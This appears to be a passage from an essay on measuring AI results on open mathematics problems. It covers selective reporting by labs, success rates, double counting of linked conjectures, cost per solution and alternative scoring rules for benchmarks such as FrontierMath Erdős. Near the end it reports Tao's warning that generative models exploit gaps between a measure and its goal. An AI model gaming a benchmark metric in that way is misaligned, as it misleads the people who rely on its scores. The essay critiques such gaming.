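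Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on the lecture that helped prompt FrontierMath Erdős, complains that most of the evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom sort his complaint into four shortcomings and add a fifth:

1. Companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
2. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost of computing.
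3. Outsiders can't tell how much people guided the system.
4. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and therefore in the model's training data.
5. Different models rarely face the same problems under the same conditions, so nobody knows which is better or when the ability first appeared.

The August results illustrate the first shortcoming. OpenAI called the ten proofs "a selection" but did not publish how many problems it had tried, an omission that Willison (2026), a programmer, noticed the same day. A month later, a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumor that the number was about 500. That would make the success rate 2%, whereas 20 attempts would make it 50%, and readers cannot work out the rate from the proofs alone.

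OpenAI's later figures show how much a success rate depends on the list of problems. In September, Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report, described an OpenAI chart for a selected set of open problems. A new internal model solved up to about 48% of them, nearly three times GPT-6 Astra's best result. The same model produced the October release, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. The 372 results amount to 9% of that number, and the full solutions to only 6%. The rates presumably differ because the 48% was the model's best result on a selected set, where OpenAI may also have used far more computing power per problem.

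OpenAI had been consulting AGMAI, an independent advisory group of mathematicians, about how to release its results. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which appeared a week before the October release, recommends that labs releasing many results at once explain how they chose the problems and say how many others "of comparable difficulty" their models failed to solve. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that the company was publishing statistics on the problems it had attempted, a clear improvement on August. But "comparable difficulty" still lets a lab leave out some failures on the grounds that those problems turned out to be harder. A list made public before the first attempt, such as the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, prevents this.

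### Linked statements and double counting

A success rate also needs the same unit in its numerator and denominator. TechSpot describes the 372 October results as groups and the 4,000 as problems. If one group answers two problems, or two groups answer the same one, the 9% is wrong.

The nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus settled in May come from seven problems, four of which it settled unambiguously. Nine out of 353 (2.5%) is a valid rate because both numbers count statements. Dividing the four problems by 353 would be invalid, since some problems supplied several statements. A single question can also produce more than one result. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved one part of Problem 741 for natural density and proved it for upper density, so someone tallying results carelessly could count that part as a proof, a disproof or both.

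GPT-6 Astra's results on the 68 conjectures can be counted in at least three ways. Its attempts produced 14 accepted solutions to five conjectures. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of Problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of Problem 126 also contain three, and that the two disproofs of Problem 1 are essentially the same. With one solution to each of the other two conjectures, that makes nine distinct arguments. A count of solved problems should use the total of five, and the repeated solutions are evidence of reliability.

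The 68 conjectures cover 65 numbered problems. Three of the conjectures belong to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem about coloring the plane, one for each possible answer (5, 6 or 7 colors). A proof that the answer is 5 would prove one conjecture and disprove the other two. This would raise a model's score by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for solving a problem that has a single conjecture.

The size of this bonus depends on how someone splits the question into conjectures. Two conjectures, "at least 6 colors are necessary" and "at least 7 colors are necessary", could cover the same three possibilities. A complete answer would then earn two points instead of three.

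The organizers can remove the bonus by grouping linked statements in advance and making each group worth one point in total. A complete answer then earns one point whether it covers the three conjectures at a third of a point each or the two at half a point each. FrontierMath Erdős would have a maximum of 66 points, with the two conjectures from Problem 713 still counted separately because neither is known to settle the other. The credit for a partial result would still depend on the split. A proof that 5 colors are not enough would earn a third of a point in the version with three conjectures and half a point in the version with two.

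Equivalent statements also belong in one group. The Riemann hypothesis, Lagarias's inequality and a polynomial equation that encodes the hypothesis would share a single point, however many of them a list contained. Sometimes one statement implies another but not the reverse. For example, blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force implies blowup with one, so a proof of blowup with a force could earn part of the group's point and a proof without a force all of it. The total would then be the same whichever was proved first.

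The organizers have to form the groups before anyone solves the problems, because any two proved statements are trivially equivalent. If a solver discovers an unexpected implication between two listed problems, it seems fair to give credit for both. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to choose problems with no immediate implications between them, apart from the Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures. They write that finding such an implication would be an interesting result in itself.

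Grouping does not help when the same idea solves different problems. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom consider it possible, though very surprising, that one insight could answer all seven. A model that found it would gain about ten percentage points. The gain would be fair, since the model would have proved seven different theorems, but readers should know that all of it came from one idea.

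### Repeated attempts and their cost

In the official run, GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures (3%) for about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Over all attempts, it settled 5 (7%) for more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution, which is more than four times the cost per solution in the official run.

The official run would have cost $20,000 if the $300 limit had worked. Because the software used another model's lower prices, the 65 attempts that ran out of budget actually cost between $545 and $572 each, so the run must have cost about $37,000. The extra money also paid for the disproof of Problem 1, which did not count. The run as it happened therefore produced three solutions at about $12,000 each.

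These prices include failures, while companies usually quote only the cost of the successful attempts. GPT-6 Astra's two official solutions cost only $218 and $247. OpenAI's estimate of about $2,000 for the ten August results also leaves out failures, and comes to about $200 each. (Willison misread it as up to $2,000 per problem.) For October, Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the average three hours of model work per result cost between $100 and $1,000. If each failure cost as much as each success, the cost per result including failures was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

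More attempts raise a score even when the model doesn't improve. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its probability of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts per problem on FrontierMath: Open Problems but only one on FrontierMath Erdős, so the same ability could produce very different percentages on the two benchmarks.

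Adding up the success rates on each conjecture better reflects how often an average attempt succeeds. GPT-6 Astra's rates on the five conjectures add up to 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 3.2, so we would expect a single pass through the list to settle about 3.2 conjectures, or 4.7% of the list. This figure is rough because there were few attempts and their budgets differed. But unlike the count of conjectures solved at least once, it doesn't tend to rise simply with more attempts.

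Mathematicians may care more about the other count, since they need only one proof. It is most informative when reported with the budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five conjectures in attempts that cost less than $300 each, four in attempts under $500 each, and all five in attempts under $700 each. Adamczewski and Bloom would like someone to measure systematically how the count changes with the budget, using the same budgets and number of attempts for every problem.

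### Weighting the same five solutions

GPT-6 Astra's five solutions are enough to show which scoring rules depend on wording. (The disproofs are those of Problems 1 and 74, and the constructions are those for Problems 1 and 571.)

Two of the rules need information that nobody recorded in advance, so the numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose a panel had assigned 3 points to Problem 1, 1 point to Problem 126, and 2 points to each of the others. Suppose it had also judged each conjecture 80% likely to be true. A standard measure of surprise gives an answer that had probability p a value of log₂(1/p), so each proof is worth 0.32 points and each disproof 2.32.

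| Rule | Original wording | Problem 74 listed as its negation | Results rewritten with functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for either direction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Totals by direction | 3 proved, 2 disproved | 4 proved, 1 disproved | 3 proved, 2 disproved |
| Totals by leading quantifier of the result | 1 "there exists", 4 "for every" | 1 "there exists", 4 "for every" | 5 "there exists", 0 "for every" |
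| Totals by kind | 3 theorems, 2 constructions | 3 theorems, 2 constructions | 3 theorems, 2 constructions |
| Weights for importance | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Weights for surprise | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

In the last column, for example, the result for Problem 1 becomes "there exists a function that gives a suitable set for every ε". Only the totals by direction and by quantifier change. If disproofs were worth two points and proofs one, GPT-6 Astra would score 7 points on the original list but 6 if Problem 74 were listed as its negation. Totals by direction are still useful for describing results on a fixed list, but proofs and disproofs should count equally in a score.

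If the person classifying the problems looks at where the work was, the wording doesn't change the totals by kind. A different person could still get different totals, such as four and one if they called Problem 571 a theorem.

Weighting problems by importance has a different weakness. People can agree on which problems matter more but disagree on how much more. Suppose one system solves one problem in the top tier of Epoch AI's four, and another solves five in the bottom tier. The second system wins by 5 to 4 if the tiers are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, but the first wins by 8 to 5 if they are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. Publishing the number of solutions in each tier avoids having to choose weights.

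Unlike the other rules, scoring by surprise also solves the problem of partial credit. Suppose experts give the three possible Hadwiger–Nelson answers, 5, 6 and 7, probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. A proof that the answer is 5 earns log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 points. Ruling out 7 first earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 point and raises the probability of 5 to 40%. A later proof that the answer is 5 then earns log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 points, for the same total of 2.32. The total doesn't depend on how the question is split into conjectures, as long as the scorer updates the probabilities after each result.

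But surprise is a poor measure of achievement. If experts had considered the Riemann hypothesis 99% likely to be true, its proof would have earned 0.01 points, and a disproof 6.6. People were surprised in November that someone had a proof, and the score doesn't reflect that. It would help to also ask experts how likely it is that anyone will settle the problem within, say, five years. Their answer would measure expected difficulty, and it should be the same for a conjecture and its negation.

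Tao warns more generally about Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He expects AI to make this worse because generative models are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it should measure, and because the industry has financial reasons to pursue results it can advertise. A single weighted total would give developers one number to optimize. The safest main score gives one point per group of linked statements, whether the result is a proof or a disproof. Totals by tier and kind can appear beside it.

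### A record for each result

Readers could recalculate the score under any of these rules if each result had a short record. The cases so far suggest seven entries for each record, which the table shows for GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Problem 1 and for OpenAI's non-sofic group.

| Entry | Problem 1 | Non-sofic group |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | There exists c > 0 such that every set of n positive whole numbers with distinct subset sums has a largest element of at least c · 2^n | Every group is sofic |
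| Direction | Disproved | Disproved |
| Kind | Construction | Construction |
| Expectation recorded beforehand | No probability, but Erdős conjectured it and offered $500 for either answer | No probability |
| Human role | People chose the problem and checked the Lean statement, but gave no help during the attempts | People prepared the manuscript with the model; OpenAI did not publish its prompts |
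| Prior literature | Tom Bohman's sets, with largest element about 0.22002 · 2^n | Two results by Gábor Kun, one of them with Andreas Thom |
| Attempts and cost | 2 of 4 attempts succeeded, for $405 and $1,384 | Attempts unknown; cost included in the $2,000 for ten successes |

The first entry should also name any linked statements, so nobody counts the same result twice. AGMAI already recommends that labs publish the prompts, time and estimated cost for each result and search the literature for related ideas, so filling in much of the record would take little extra work. Only the expectation can't be filled in later. The kind may have to wait until someone understands the proof, as with Problem 571. Tao would go further and regard a proof as incomplete until a human can properly explain it, even if Lean has accepted it.

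One objection is that more judgment makes scores less comparable. If one panel calls Problem 571 a construction and another calls a similar result a theorem, comparing the panels' totals for each kind of result will be misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom make a related criticism of First Proof, calling its expert grading subjective.

Subjective judgments don't undermine comparisons between models if people make them before the models run. Bloom chose his 68 conjectures subjectively, but he did so in advance, so every model faces the same list. Experts can also give probabilities and importance ratings in advance. Direction, attempts and cost come from the statement and the logs, but people usually have to judge kind, human role and prior literature after seeing the result. A benchmark can keep these three out of its main score by fixing the amount of human help and using problems that were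 open when the models' training data ended. Company announcements can't avoid such judgments, because whether AI solved an open problem at all depends on the human role and the prior literature. Totals compiled from announcements will therefore be less comparable than benchmark scores, even with a complete record for every result.
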